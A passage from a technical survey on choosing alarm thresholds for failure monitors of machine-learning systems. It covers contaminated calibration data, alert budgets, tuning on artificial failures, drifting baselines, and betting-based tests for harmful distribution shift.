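A 5% bound on misses therefore requires at least 19 recorded failures. The threshold that meets this bound may be lower than the one needed to limit false alarms on successful runs, and then no constant threshold on that score can guarantee both. The bound also covers only failures exchangeable with the recorded ones, so 19 recordings of dropped cables provide no guarantee about detecting a cable plugged into the wrong socket.

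## Setting the threshold from unlabelled records or artificial failures

Often nobody has checked which past runs succeeded. A team may have months of logs from a working system, mostly normal but with an unknown number of failures. The team can set a threshold from these unlabelled logs, or create artificial failures and tune the threshold on those.

The simplest rule for unlabelled logs is to flag a fixed share of the highest scores, say the top 1%. Suppose every failure scores higher than every normal case. If failures make up 0.5% of the log, the rule catches them all and also flags about 0.5% of normal cases. If they make up 2%, it misses half of them and raises no false alarms. The rule flags 1% of cases either way, so the engineer can't tell from the number of flags which has happened.

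### Failures hidden in the calibration data

One hidden failure can ruin a threshold set at the highest recorded score. Correia, Goos and colleagues (2025), in *DQS*, tested this rule on simulated recordings of a car's powertrain, using growing amounts of unlabelled data:

| Unlabelled data | $F_1$, highest recorded score | $F_1$, best possible threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 7 days | 0.16 | 0.38 |
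| 14 days | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| 21 days | 0.06 | 0.58 |
| 28 days | 0.04 | 0.68 |

More data improved the anomaly score but made the monitor worse, because a longer record contains more anomalies and therefore a higher maximum.

Conformal calibration, which sets the threshold by rank, degrades more gradually, and unlabelled failures harm it most when the target false-alarm rate is low. For example, if the 20 highest-scoring of 1,000 recorded runs are failures, a 5% target puts 49 runs above the threshold. Of these, 29 are normal, so 3.0% of normal runs cause false alarms. With a 1% target, the threshold is the score of a failed run, so only nine of the 20 failures are above it. The monitor would then miss about half of any similar failures in future.

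*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) proved that the bound on false alarms still holds as long as the hidden anomalies tend to score higher than normal cases. It also measured the loss of detections on six image datasets. The table gives the averages for a 1% target, with detections as a multiple of those from the untreated data.

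| Treatment of calibration data | False alarms, 1% hidden anomalies | Detections | False alarms, 5% hidden anomalies | Detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.00 | 0.4% | 1.00 |
| Remove every anomaly (needs full labels) | 1.0% | 1.17 | 0.9% | 1.96 |
| Remove the highest scores unchecked | 1.7% | 1.66 | 3.6% | 4.16 |
| Check the 50 highest scores, remove real anomalies | 1.0% | 1.17 | 0.8% | 1.79 |

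Calibrating on untreated data with 5% hidden anomalies gave about half the detections that clean data would have given. Checking 50 cases recovered most of the lost detections. Calibrating on 50 randomly chosen, checked cases alone gave no detections, because a 1% target needs at least 99 calibration scores.

Hidden failures can also have low scores. A robot that freezes, for example, may score very low on a measure of jerky movement. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026), which applies the method to particle physics, warns that such failures can push the false-alarm rate above the target. The excess is small if they are few. Even if they make up 5% of the log, a 5% target gives a false-alarm rate of about 5.3%. The larger problem is that the monitor will miss them at any reasonable threshold.

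### Removing suspicious records

Trimming means discarding the most suspicious records before setting the threshold. In the table above, Bashari and colleagues removed exactly as many high scores as there were anomalies, and false alarms still rose to 3.6%. Some of the discarded scores belonged to normal cases, so the remaining data had too few high normal scores and the threshold was too low. If the score could not distinguish anomalies from normal cases, removing the top 5% and then setting the threshold to flag the top 1% of the rest would have produced false alarms in about 6% of normal cases.

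*Safe Urban Traffic Control via Uncertainty-Aware Conformal Prediction and World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discards the highest 2% of scores before setting its threshold, on the grounds that anomalies rarely affect more than 2% of time steps in city traffic. Its stated bound on the false-alarm rate is the target plus four percentage points, so a 1% target allows a rate of up to 5%. If the records contained no anomalies, discarding those scores would by itself raise the rate from 1% to about 3%.

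Wang (2026), in *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?*, works out when trimming helps. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the records are failures, and trimming keeps a share $p_d$ of failures and $p_c$ of normal records, the share of failures left is

$$\tilde\varepsilon = \frac{\varepsilon\,p_d}{(1-\varepsilon)\,p_c+\varepsilon\,p_d}.$$

Suppose 2% of records are failures. If trimming keeps 20% of the failures and 95% of the normal records, failures make up only 0.43% of the remaining records. If trimming keeps the same fraction of both, failures still make up 2%.

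Trimming must also leave the distribution of normal scores unchanged, so Wang recommends choosing which records to discard by a measure that is unrelated to the monitor's score among normal cases. Discarding the records with the highest monitor scores would change the distribution. A numerical guarantee also requires an independent sample of checked records, because $p_d$ and $p_c$ cannot be determined from an unlabelled log.

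### Estimating the share of failures

An engineer who knew what share of cases were failures could reasonably flag that share of cases, taking those with the highest scores. *Estimating the Contamination Factor's Distribution in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Perini, Bürkner and Klami, 2022) presents a way to estimate the share without labels. The method scores every case with ten different detectors and groups cases with similar scores. Starting with the most extreme group, it estimates the probability that each group consists of anomalies, then combines these probabilities with the group sizes to estimate the overall share.

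The method assumes that each group is entirely normal or entirely anomalous, and that a group can be anomalous only if every more extreme group is too. It also caps the share of anomalies at about 25%. The user must supply the probability that the data contain no anomalies and the probability that more than 15% of the data are anomalies. Perini and colleagues set both to 1% by default.

Across 22 datasets, the estimates of the anomaly share were wrong by 2.6 percentage points on average, compared with 3.3 for the best of 21 simpler rules. That accuracy is useful when a tenth of cases are anomalies, but poor when failures are rare. If the true share is 1% and the estimate is 3.6%, the monitor flags 2.6% of normal cases even if it ranks every anomaly above every normal case. The grouping can also misclassify rare, harmless conditions as failures. For example, a few night drives in a log of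 daytime driving might form their own extreme group.

Robust statistics avoid estimating the share by relying on the middle of the data, which a few failures hardly affect. One of the simpler rules in the comparison sets the threshold at

$$Q_3 + 1.5\,(Q_3-Q_1),$$

where a quarter of scores are below $Q_1$ and a quarter are above $Q_3$. For the worked monitor's normally distributed scores, this gives a false-alarm rate of 0.35% per step. If high-scoring failures make up 2% of the records, the rate falls only to 0.26%. But the rule assumes a particular shape of distribution. For the gamma curve that Stocco and Calzana fitted to SelfOracle's scores, it would flag about 1.2% of normal steps.

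*Constraining Anomaly Detection with Anomaly-Free Regions* (2024) adds the outside knowledge that a region of the data contains no anomalies. The method can work without labels by assuming that crowded, central regions are free of anomalies, but that assumption fails for a system that often makes the same mistake on ordinary input. If no single estimate of the share of anomalies is defensible, an engineer can report results for a full range of assumed shares, as *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) does.

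### Alert budgets

An engineer can also start from the number of alarms that people have time to review. If they can review $M$ alarms for every $N$ scores, the threshold should flag a share

$$\beta = \frac{M}{N}.$$

In *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors*, Bridges, Jamieson and Reed (2017) applied this rule to 2,492 detectors on a simulated computer network. Each internal address had one detector for the ports it used and one for the balance of data sent and received. The researchers converted every score to a p-value to put all the scores on the same scale. An event's p-value is the probability, under the detector's model, of an event at least as unlikely. If the models are right, a p-value threshold of $\beta$ flags at most a share $\beta$ of events on average, even while the models keep updating.

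The detectors produced 1,565,596 scores in 337 minutes, so a budget of one alert a minute gives a threshold of about 0.000215. Bridges and colleagues compared this threshold with the common rule of thumb, 0.003, and with an adaptive threshold that divides the budget by the previous minute's traffic.

| p-value threshold | Alerts per minute | Attack events flagged | Alerts that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
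| 0.003 | about 14 | 7.6% | 73% |
| 0.000215 | 0.64 | 0.4% | 86% |
| Adaptive | 0.43 | 0.2% | 32% |

Both budgeted thresholds stayed within the limit on average. The low detection rates are for individual events, but an analyst needs only a few alerts to notice an attack. The attacker's first scan of the network still produced nearly 50 alerts with the adaptive threshold.

Traffic roughly doubled during the attack, partly because of how the researchers had combined the recordings, and this made the adaptive threshold stricter. A real attacker could flood the network to hide other activity, so Bridges and colleagues recommend a separate detector for traffic volume.

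The detector exceeded its alert budget in a second test, on real traffic from an office of about 50 researchers. It used a normal distribution fitted without the most unusual 15% of the data, to keep hidden attacks from distorting the fit. This made the tails much too thin, so a threshold that should have produced two alerts produced more than 60. Bridges and colleagues treat such a mismatch as a useful warning that the model is wrong. A threshold taken from the ranking of recent scores would not depend on the fitted tail.

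Fixed budgets are still used. Anthropic set the threshold of its weapons probe with one, and *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) uses a false-alarm rate of 0.1% for industrial plants. For a detector that produces one score a second, that rate would mean about 86 false alarms a day.

A fixed review budget keeps the workload constant, but the number of missed failures can still vary. Suppose reviewers check the 50 highest-scoring of 10,000 runs each day. On a day with no failures, they review 50 false alarms. On a day with 20 high-scoring failures, they find all 20. If a faulty software update causes 400 failures in one day, they still review only 50 runs and miss at least 350 failures. A fixed threshold would reveal the surge because the number of alarms would rise far above 50, but neither approach finds failures with ordinary scores.

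### Tuning on artificial failures

Engineers can create labelled artificial failures by injecting faults into a system, altering its inputs or using data from other sources. They can then choose the threshold that best separates these failures from normal cases. This threshold will suit real failures only if their scores are similar to those of the artificial ones.

#### Known, unknown and generic threats

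Dang and colleagues tested this on a large scale. They combined three image datasets, two classifier networks and four scores into 24 monitors, each meant to reject the images that its classifier got wrong. Every monitor faced nine threats:

- three sets of images from unfamiliar classes
- three alterations: brightness, pixelation and blur
- three adversarial attacks, which change an image slightly to make the classifier err

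For each monitor and threat, the researchers tuned the threshold on four kinds of data: ordinary images alone, and ordinary images combined with the threat used in the test, with the other eight threats, or with all nine. They always tested on separate images.

The threshold was first chosen to give the highest $F_1$ score. In 116 of the 864 experiments, that threshold rejected every image. If a share $\pi$ of the predictions are wrong, rejecting every image gives an $F_1$ of $2\pi/(1+\pi)$. When 60% are wrong, this is 0.75, the same as for a monitor with 75% precision and a 75% detection rate. Thresholds that rejected every image were more likely when the tuning set contained many threats, because more of the predictions were then wrong.

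Dang and colleagues then tried two remedies. One was to rebalance the data by repeating cases from the smaller class before calculating $F_1$. The other was to use the g-mean,

$$\sqrt{d\,(1-f)},$$

where $d$ is the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, both per image. Rejecting everything makes $f$ equal to 1 and the g-mean zero.

Tuning worked best on the same threat that appeared later. When the tuning data already included the other eight threats, adding the ninth made no significant difference, because its images were a small part of the mixture. For a team that doesn't know which threat to expect, the best choice was to tune on ordinary data using the g-mean. This gave a higher g-mean than tuning on generic threats using rebalanced $F_1$, and the $F_1$ scores of the two methods did not differ significantly.

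In one example, the result varied widely with the tuning data, although the monitor, its score and the test images stayed the same, with an AUROC of 0.85. The researchers chose this example partly because its results varied so much.

| Tuning data | Errors caught, g-mean | False alarms | Errors caught, rebalanced $F_1$ | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 91% | 32% | 97% | 45% |
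| Plus the threat later met | 88% | 29% | 91% | 32% |
| Plus the other eight threats | 61% | 16% | 94% | 35% |

Generic threats moved the g-mean threshold too high here because they included heavily altered images that the classifier still got right, and a higher threshold avoided rejecting those images. With this threshold, the monitor missed 39% of the errors under the actual attack.

Even the "ordinary data" method needs labels. The classifiers got between 7% and 27% of ordinary test images wrong, and Dang and colleagues needed to know which ones to calculate the g-mean. A robotics team that has only successful runs or unlabelled logs cannot do this. The statistical tests compare average ranks, so they indicate which method tends to perform better but not by how much. The experiments also covered only image classifiers.

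#### Later tests

Blakely's study tests whether results on artificial failures carry over from a simulator to a real plant. It alters recordings of normal operation to imitate cyberattacks, for instance by making a sensor's readings drift or replaying old ones. It applies the same method to a simulated chemical process and a real facility that circulates liquid sodium.

At the 0.1% budget and the second of four severity levels, classical statistical detectors had a 100% detection rate on six of the seven disturbances in the simulator. Detection rates on the plant data differed from those in the simulator, and neural networks had the lowest. The ranking of the 11 detectors was more stable and correlated positively between the simulator and the plant. Artificial failures in a simulator may therefore help a team choose a score, even though they don't predict how many failures it will catch at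 a given threshold.

The usefulness of artificial failures also depends on their severity. *Visual Anomaly Synthesis for Model Selection in Data Scarcity* (2026) used artificial defects to choose an inspection model for each type of product. On average, the chosen models' AUROC was 0.016 below that of the best available model when the defects were mild, 0.024 when they were moderate and 0.025 when they were severe. Severity matters for setting thresholds too, because a severe failure scores above every candidate threshold and so doesn't help in choosing between them.

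Staged robot failures are often too severe. Grambow, Fenner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Anomaly detection for generic failure monitoring in robotic assembly, screwing and manipulation* that many earlier tests used outside disturbances, such as a person hitting the arm, which change the sensor readings far more than a misaligned plug does. Their 140 failed runs included subtle faults. Detection was reliable in cabling and screwing, with AUROCs above 0.96, but in polishing it was reliable only for severe failures.

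The proportion of artificial failures in the training data can also distort a threshold. *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025) describes a classifier for a space launcher that was trained on data in which 75% of cases were faults, but used where 15% were. The paper suggests raising the threshold on the predicted fault probability from 0.75 to 0.83. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, Bayes' rule gives a threshold of 0.94. The paper notes that the true share of faults would be hard to estimate in practice.

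*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) recommends basing artificial failures on a safety analysis of the particular system. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), which injects faults into systems of AI agents, compares each faulty run with a matching fault-free one to confirm that the fault had its intended effect. It repairs injections that fail this check instead of dropping them, because dropping them would leave mostly easy cases. Even a carefully designed set covers only the faults that someone thought of, so *ARGUS* (2026), a framework for monitoring particle detectors, lets operators add failures they have observed and measure the detection rates again.

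### Checking a sample by hand

A few labels from the system's own records can be more useful for choosing the threshold than many artificial failures. Correia and colleagues chose the threshold using labels they requested in five rounds over 28 days. With one recording labelled per round, the $F_1$ score reached 0.53, compared with 0.04 when the threshold was set at the highest recorded anomaly score.

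That result came from selecting recordings whose scores were least like those of the recordings already labelled. Labelling the highest-scoring recording each time gave 0.24, and labelling a random one gave 0.16. With ten labels per round, random selection did best at 0.60, but the results varied too much between trials to show which method is best. When 30% of the labels were wrong, random selection fell to 0.21, while the other two methods stayed at about 0.5.

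Choosing a threshold requires labels for runs on both sides of it. Reviewers usually look only at alarms, so they learn how many alarms are false but not how many failures the monitor missed. Suppose a monitor flags 100 of 10,000 runs, and reviewers confirm that 40 are failures. They then check a random sample of the 9,900 unflagged runs and find no failures. The table gives the largest number of missed failures consistent with that result at 95% confidence.

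| Unflagged runs checked | Missed failures could be as many as | Detection rate could be as low as |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 290 | 12% |
| 300 | 96 | 29% |
| 1,000 | 28 | 59% |
| 3,000 | 8 | 83% |

The monitor could be missing more than two thirds of failures even if a sample of 300 records contains none. If the sample contained three failures, the best estimate would be 99 missed failures, with a 95% range of roughly 20 to 290.

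Reviewers can learn more about the threshold by concentrating on runs just below it. If they check 300 of the 1,000 highest-scoring unflagged runs and find no failures, that group probably contains at most eight. Lowering the threshold to include the whole group would then add up to 1,000 alarms for very few detections. But if they found no failures in a sample of 300 from the other 8,900 runs, those runs could still contain up to about 87. These failures would have low scores, so finding them would take a larger random sample or a different score.

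## Setting the threshold when normal behaviour changes

A threshold set from past records keeps its false-alarm rate only while the distribution of normal scores stays the same. The scores can shift even though nothing has gone wrong, for example when a camera gets dirty, users start sending longer prompts, or developers retrain the model. In the FAIL-Detect tests on a real robot, some scores flagged nearly every successful run in altered settings.

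The table shows how small changes in normal behaviour affect the monitor from the worked example, with no smoothing and a threshold fixed at 3.09. Trouble still raises the mean score by 1.

| Change in normal scores | False alarms per hour | Abnormal steps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 1.8% |
| Mean rises by 0.5 | 173 | 5.6% |
| Mean falls by 0.5 | 6 | 0.5% |
| Spread grows by 20% | 180 | 4.1% |

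Operators will notice the extra false alarms when the mean rises. They are less likely to notice a fall in the mean, which reduces false alarms but also cuts detections by almost three quarters.

### Thresholds that follow recent data

Radar engineers have long dealt with this problem, because echoes from waves and rain vary with place and weather. They use a constant false-alarm-rate detector, which sets the threshold for each cell of the radar picture by averaging the power in the $N$ surrounding cells and multiplying that average by a fixed factor. It skips the cells right beside the one being tested, since a target's echo may spill into them.

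If the noise power follows an exponential distribution, the factor for a false-alarm rate of $p$ per cell is

$$N\left(p^{-1/N}-1\right).$$

For a false alarm rate of one in 1,000 cells, the threshold must be 8.6 times the average noise measured in 16 surrounding cells, or 7.7 times the average in 32. If the average noise were known exactly, the factor would be 6.9. A small neighbourhood therefore needs a higher threshold, which hides weak targets, but a large neighbourhood may include both calm and rough water.

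A monitor of a learned system can do the same over time instead of space. It computes a baseline, the mean and standard deviation of the last $B$ scores, and raises an alarm when the current score is, say, 3 standard deviations above the mean. A short baseline gives noisy estimates, which cause extra false alarms. If the monitor in the worked example compares a 25-step average with the mean of the 100 steps before it, using a threshold set for an exactly known mean, it raises almost three times as many false alarms as intended. With the mean of the 1,000 steps before it, it raises only about 14% more than intended. But a 1,000-step baseline takes 100 seconds to adjust fully to a harmless jump in the scores, and false alarms are more frequent until it does.

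### How a moving baseline hides slow drift

The main danger of a moving baseline is that it also adapts to faults. If the score drifts upwards by $s$ per step, the average of the last $B$ scores trails the current level by about

$$\frac{sB}{2}.$$

With $B=1{,}000$ and an alarm at 3 standard deviations, the gap reaches the threshold only if $s$ is at least 0.006 standard deviations per step. A monitor that first smooths out most of the noise would raise no alarm for a slower drift, even though a drift just below this limit moves the score by more than 200 standard deviations in an hour.

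Noisy single scores give only a faint sign of drift. With a drift of 0.001 per step, the gap settles at 0.5, and the share of steps in alarm rises from 0.13% to 0.62% and stays there however far the score moves. After an hour the score is 36 standard deviations above its starting level, so a fixed threshold would trigger an alarm at every step.

Another common design adjusts the threshold directly after each step. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, analyses the rule

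$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta\,(e_t-\alpha),$$

where $q_t$ is the threshold, $e_t$ is 1 if the step raised an alarm and 0 if not, $\alpha$ is the target alarm rate and $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. With $\alpha=1\%$ and $\eta=0.05$, each alarm raises the threshold by 0.0495 and each quiet step lowers it by 0.0005. As long as the threshold stays within a bounded range, the long-run alarm rate must equal 1%, whatever the scores do.

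A lasting fault therefore produces only a limited number of extra alarms. Atarmla proves that a permanent rise of $\delta$ in the scores adds $\delta/\eta$ alarms in total, give or take one. In this example, a rise of 2 adds 40 alarms, and the rate then returns to 1% even though the fault is still present. A steady drift of $c$ per step raises the alarm rate by $c/\eta$ for as long as it lasts. A drift of 0.0001 per step raises the rate from 1% to 1.2%, which adds 72 alarms an hour to the usual 360.

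An engineer could detect that drift by watching the alarm rate. The rate varies less than it would if alarms were independent, because each alarm raises the threshold and makes the next one less likely. By Atarmla's formulas, a check set at 3 standard deviations needs about 4,100 steps to detect the drift if it accounts for this effect, and about 22,300 if it treats alarms as independent. The number of extra alarms equals the change in the threshold divided by $\eta$, so plotting the threshold over time gives the same information.

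No rule can fully separate harmless drift from faults using the scores alone. Suppose a monitor must maintain its false-alarm rate when the scores drift harmlessly by up to $v$ per step in either direction. A fault that pushes the scores up by $2v$ per step during a harmless downward drift of $v$ produces the same scores as a harmless upward drift of $v$, so the monitor can't flag one without flagging the other. Telling them apart requires other information, such as labels or a second measurement.

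### Keeping an older reference

One remedy is to keep a frozen reference, recorded while the system was known to work well, beside the moving baseline. The moving baseline helps detect sudden changes, and the difference between the two reveals slow ones. With a drift of 0.001 per step, the mean of the last 1,000 scores is 0.5 above the reference after 1,000 steps, which is about 16 times its standard error if the scores are independent. However, a lasting harmless change also triggers this alarm, which stays on until someone checks the system and approves a new reference.

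Using several baselines of different lengths is a compromise. With alarms at 3 standard deviations, baselines of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 steps miss drifts slower than 0.06, 0.006 and 0.0006 standard deviations per step. The longest takes almost 17 minutes to adjust to a harmless jump, and each added baseline takes a share of the permitted false alarms.

ADWIN, short for "adaptive windowing", chooses the length from the data. Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced it in 2007. It keeps adding new values to its window and repeatedly tries splitting the window into an older part of $n_0$ values and a newer part of $n_1$. For values between 0 and 1, it drops the older part if the two averages differ by more than

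$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_0}+\frac{1}{n_1}\right)\ln\frac{4n}{\delta}}, \qquad n=n_0+n_1.$$

Here $\delta$ limits the chance of a false cut at any one step, assuming independent values. With $\delta=0.002$, the averages of 900 old values and 100 new ones must differ by 0.28 to cause a cut, but the averages of two halves of 5,000 values each need to differ by only 0.06. The window grows until a change is detected, so a slow drift eventually shows. A drift of 0.00001 per step would cause a cut after about 11,000 steps, when the value has risen by 0.11.

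After ADWIN cuts older data from its window, it treats the new level as normal. It therefore protects against slow faults only if someone investigates the cuts or the monitor also compares the new level with a fixed reference.

### Adaptive conformal methods need feedback

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced adaptive conformal inference in 2021 for models that output a set of possible answers. The method makes later sets larger after each miss, when the set leaves out the true answer, and slightly smaller after each success. If the sets should contain the true answer 90% of the time, this keeps the long-run miss rate near 10% even when the data change, but the method needs the true answer after each prediction.

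For a failure monitor, the equivalent feedback is whether each alarm was false. An operator who investigates alarms can supply it, and the monitor can then leave confirmed failures out of the threshold update. Without that check, as in the rule that Atarmla analyses, every alarm counts as false, so the threshold rises during a real failure just as it does during harmless change.

Even with correct feedback, the method adjusts to harmful changes without raising an alarm. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) tested it on a language model answering multiple-choice questions with ten options, with a target miss rate of 10%. When the questions shifted to a harder mix, the adaptive method kept its miss rate at 10.7% by giving sets of 8.9 options on average. It raised no alarm, although sets that large are of little use. A fixed threshold gave smaller sets, averaging 5.7 options, but missed the right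 answer 48.6% of the time.

Other methods give past scores unequal weights when they set the threshold. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) learns these weights and gives a bound on false alarms that doesn't require exchangeable scores. Such bounds generally loosen as the weighted past scores differ more from current ones, so they can't guarantee the target false-alarm rate after an abrupt change.

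### Betting that something has changed

A monitor that repeatedly tests for change risks a false alarm with every test. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated a standard test set to a 10% false-alarm rate. The test kept to that rate when used once, but quickly exceeded it when recalculated as data arrived.

Tests built as bets avoid this. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and at each step bets part of it that something has changed. The odds are set so that the monitor breaks even or loses slightly on average as long as nothing has changed.

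Suppose that a normal score has at most a 10% chance of being "high", whatever came before it. Let $z_t$ be 1 if the score is high and 0 if not. With a stake of 2, the money $M_t$ changes by

$$M_t = M_{t-1}\,\bigl(1+2\,(z_t-0.1)\bigr),$$

so a high score multiplies it by 2.8 and any other score by 0.8. In normal operation the average factor is at most $0.1\times 2.8+0.9\times 0.8=1$.

Here are twelve steps after a change:

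| Step | High? | Money |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 0.80 |
| 2 | no | 0.64 |
| 3 | yes | 1.79 |
| 4 | no | 1.43 |
| 5 | yes | 4.01 |
| 6 | yes | 11.2 |
| 7 | no | 9.0 |
| 8 | yes | 25.2 |
| 9 | no | 20.1 |
| 10 | yes | 56.4 |
| 11 | no | 45.1 |
| 12 | yes | 126 (alarm) |

The alarm level is 100, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%. This follows from Ville's inequality (1939). If the bettor stops on reaching $1/\alpha$ (here 100), the expected final sum is at least $1/\alpha$ times the probability of getting there. A fair or losing game that starts with 1 can't have an expected final sum above 1, so that probability is at most $\alpha$. The limit covers the whole life of the monitor, however often anyone checks it.

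The bet has to be fair given everything seen so far, and it may not be when scores are correlated. A single moment of glare could cause five high scores in a row, which multiply the money by 172, enough to raise an alarm. Betting once per run, or on frames far enough apart, reduces this problem.

#### Limiting how often false alarms come

A single bet works poorly when the change comes late. If 40% of scores are high after a change, the money takes about 17 steps to grow from 1 to 100. In normal operation, it typically shrinks by about 9% per step. After 1,000 normal steps, recovering the losses would take roughly 350 extra steps. A strategy that lowers the stake during losses does better, but an early loss still slows detection.

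An e-detector solves this by starting a new bet with a fresh unit at every step. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, developed the approach for data whose distribution is unknown. One version adds up the money from all the bets:

$$M_t = (1+M_{t-1})\,(1+\lambda_t r_t),$$

where $\lambda_t$ is the stake and $r_t$ is the payoff, which averages at most zero in normal operation. Another version takes the largest sum from any one bet, much as a CUSUM keeps the strongest evidence from any starting point.

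The guarantee is weaker than Ville's. An alarm level of 100 now means an average run length of at least 100 steps in normal operation, instead of a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. At ten scores a second, that could mean a false alarm every ten seconds on average. Limiting false alarms to an average of one an hour requires a level of 36,000. At that level, the monitor in the example above would detect the change in under 40 steps, even if the change came after hours of normal operation.

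Betting replaces the smoothing window with a stake, and the false-alarm target sets the alarm level. The engineer still has to choose what to bet on, how much to stake and which records define normal behaviour. The stake matters in much the same way as the allowance in a CUSUM. If only 20% of scores are high after a change, the wealth takes about 170 steps to reach 100 with a stake of 2, but about 100 steps with a stake of 1.1, the best for that change.

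In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) let the monitor change what it bets on as it learns. At each step, the monitor uses past data to choose a measure that should have risen if a change has occurred. For example, a language model can propose a concept that seems more common in recent text. The bet's payoff is the measure's value on the next observation minus its average over a calibration set from before the change.

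The monitor must choose the measure without using the calibration set. The bound on run length becomes exact only as that set grows, but in the experiments 30 calibration cases were enough to control false alarms well. On three real datasets, including records from an AI system that writes clinical notes, these adaptive monitors detected changes faster than fixed ones at the same false-alarm level.

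### Harmful and harmless change

The tests described so far detect changes that may be harmless. Podkopaev and Ramdas look for harm directly by tracking a deployed model's error rate. They use labelled data collected before deployment to calculate an upper confidence limit on the model's original error rate. They also calculate a lower confidence limit on its error rate since deployment, which remains valid however often anyone checks it. The monitor raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance.

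In one experiment, an image classifier trained on clean handwritten digits was given altered ones in batches of 50, with the tolerance set at 10 percentage points. Only shifting the digits within the image was consistently harmful, although to a person it looks like the mildest alteration. In a test on photographs with three levels of fog, only the thickest fog consistently did enough harm to raise an alarm. A monitor that detects unusual images would probably have flagged the harmless alterations too.

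The pre-deployment reference stays fixed, so a slow decline can't shift it. But when conditions keep changing, the method tracks the average error since deployment, so earlier results dilute late failures. Suppose a model has a 5% error rate for 10,000 cases and then a 25% rate, with a tolerance of 5 points. The average passes the 10% limit only after another 3,333 cases, even if the error rates are measured exactly.

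Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, apply a change detector to the same problem. The detector's expected delay varies inversely with the increase in error, so mild harm takes longer to detect.

#### Shorter windows for error tracking

In *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) instead bet that the current error rate is above a limit. In their main test, a detector had to pick out house numbers from a stream of photographs that otherwise showed ordinary objects. The share of house numbers rose by 5 percentage points every 200 steps. The monitor received feedback on whether each decision was right, and tested about 100 candidate thresholds for the detector against a 10% limit on errors. The test of each threshold allowed a 10% chance of a false alarm.

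The table compares betting with a plain average of recent errors. "Too many false alarms" is the share of candidate thresholds whose false-alarm rate exceeded 10% over 50 repetitions.

| Labels used | Delay, plain average | Too many false alarms | Delay, betting | Too many false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 408 steps | 4% | 563 steps | 0% |
| Last 200 | 180 steps | 4% | 355 steps | 0% |
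| Last 50 | 77 steps | 71% | 349 steps | 0% |
| Last 10 | 37 steps | 73% | 394 steps | 0% |

Shortening the window made the plain average detect changes much faster, but with windows of 50 labels or fewer it usually exceeded the false-alarm limit. Part of its apparent speed comes from those false alarms, which count as negative delays. The betting method never exceeded the limit, and its delay barely changed between windows of 10 and 200 labels. With ten labels per step instead of one, the delay for the 50-step window fell from 349 to 176 steps.

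A window helped more when the model had worked well for a long time before declining. In a test on a ship's gas turbine whose compressor slowly wore out, using only the last 200 labels cut the betting method's delay from 1,416 to 419 steps.

#### Adjusting for a different mix of inputs

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) applies the ranking argument behind conformal calibration to a model's errors, and uses a betting test to check whether new errors still rank evenly among earlier ones. When the mix of inputs changes, the monitor gives more weight to earlier cases that resemble the new ones, then tests whether the errors are still normal for such cases.

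On US medical spending data, a shift in the mix of people made the model's prediction ranges slightly more reliable. A standard test still raised an alarm, but the weighted test did not. On photographs with altered brightness, the weighted test raised no alarm at mild and moderate levels but did at the most severe.

Prinster and colleagues also measured the delay when the relation between inputs and correct answers changed, which is usually harmful. They compared their test with Podkopaev and Ramdas's error tracking under both kinds of guarantee:

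| Data | WATCH, 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm | Error tracking, same limit | WATCH, run length of 20,000 | Error tracking, same limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

Measured in observations, WATCH was three to five times faster under the stricter guarantee, but most of that advantage disappeared when both methods could restart. The run-length guarantee is probably the better choice for a system that people will inspect and reset anyway.

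The theory behind the weighted test assumes that new data may depend on which values came before, but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues added this condition in a correction that didn't affect their experiments.

### Tracking errors with few labels or none

All these error-tracking methods need the true label for every case, or at least for many. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses one true label and 15 unlabelled cases per step. A second model predicts the missing labels, and the true labels correct the average bias in its predictions. The false-alarm guarantee therefore holds even if the predictions are poor, though better predictions give faster alarms.

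They tested this on an image classifier facing growing noise and on a small language model that began to receive questions it couldn't answer.

| Task | Error passes the limit | Alarm with guessed labels | Alarm with true labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | step 600 | about step 760 | about step 800 |
| Questions | step 280 | about step 500 | about step 530 |

The guessed labels shortened the delays by 30 to 40 steps, but delays of 160 and 220 steps remained. On the language task, the average alarm came at step 509 with a small labelling model and at step 450 with GPT-4.1. A method that used no true labels raised no alarm in the image test.

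Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) had more success without labels after deployment in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*. Before deployment, they use labelled data to train a second model that estimates the first model's error on each input. They then choose a cut-off on this estimate that picks out high-error cases with few mistakes. After deployment, the monitor tracks the share of cases above the cut-off and raises an alarm when that share has clearly risen.

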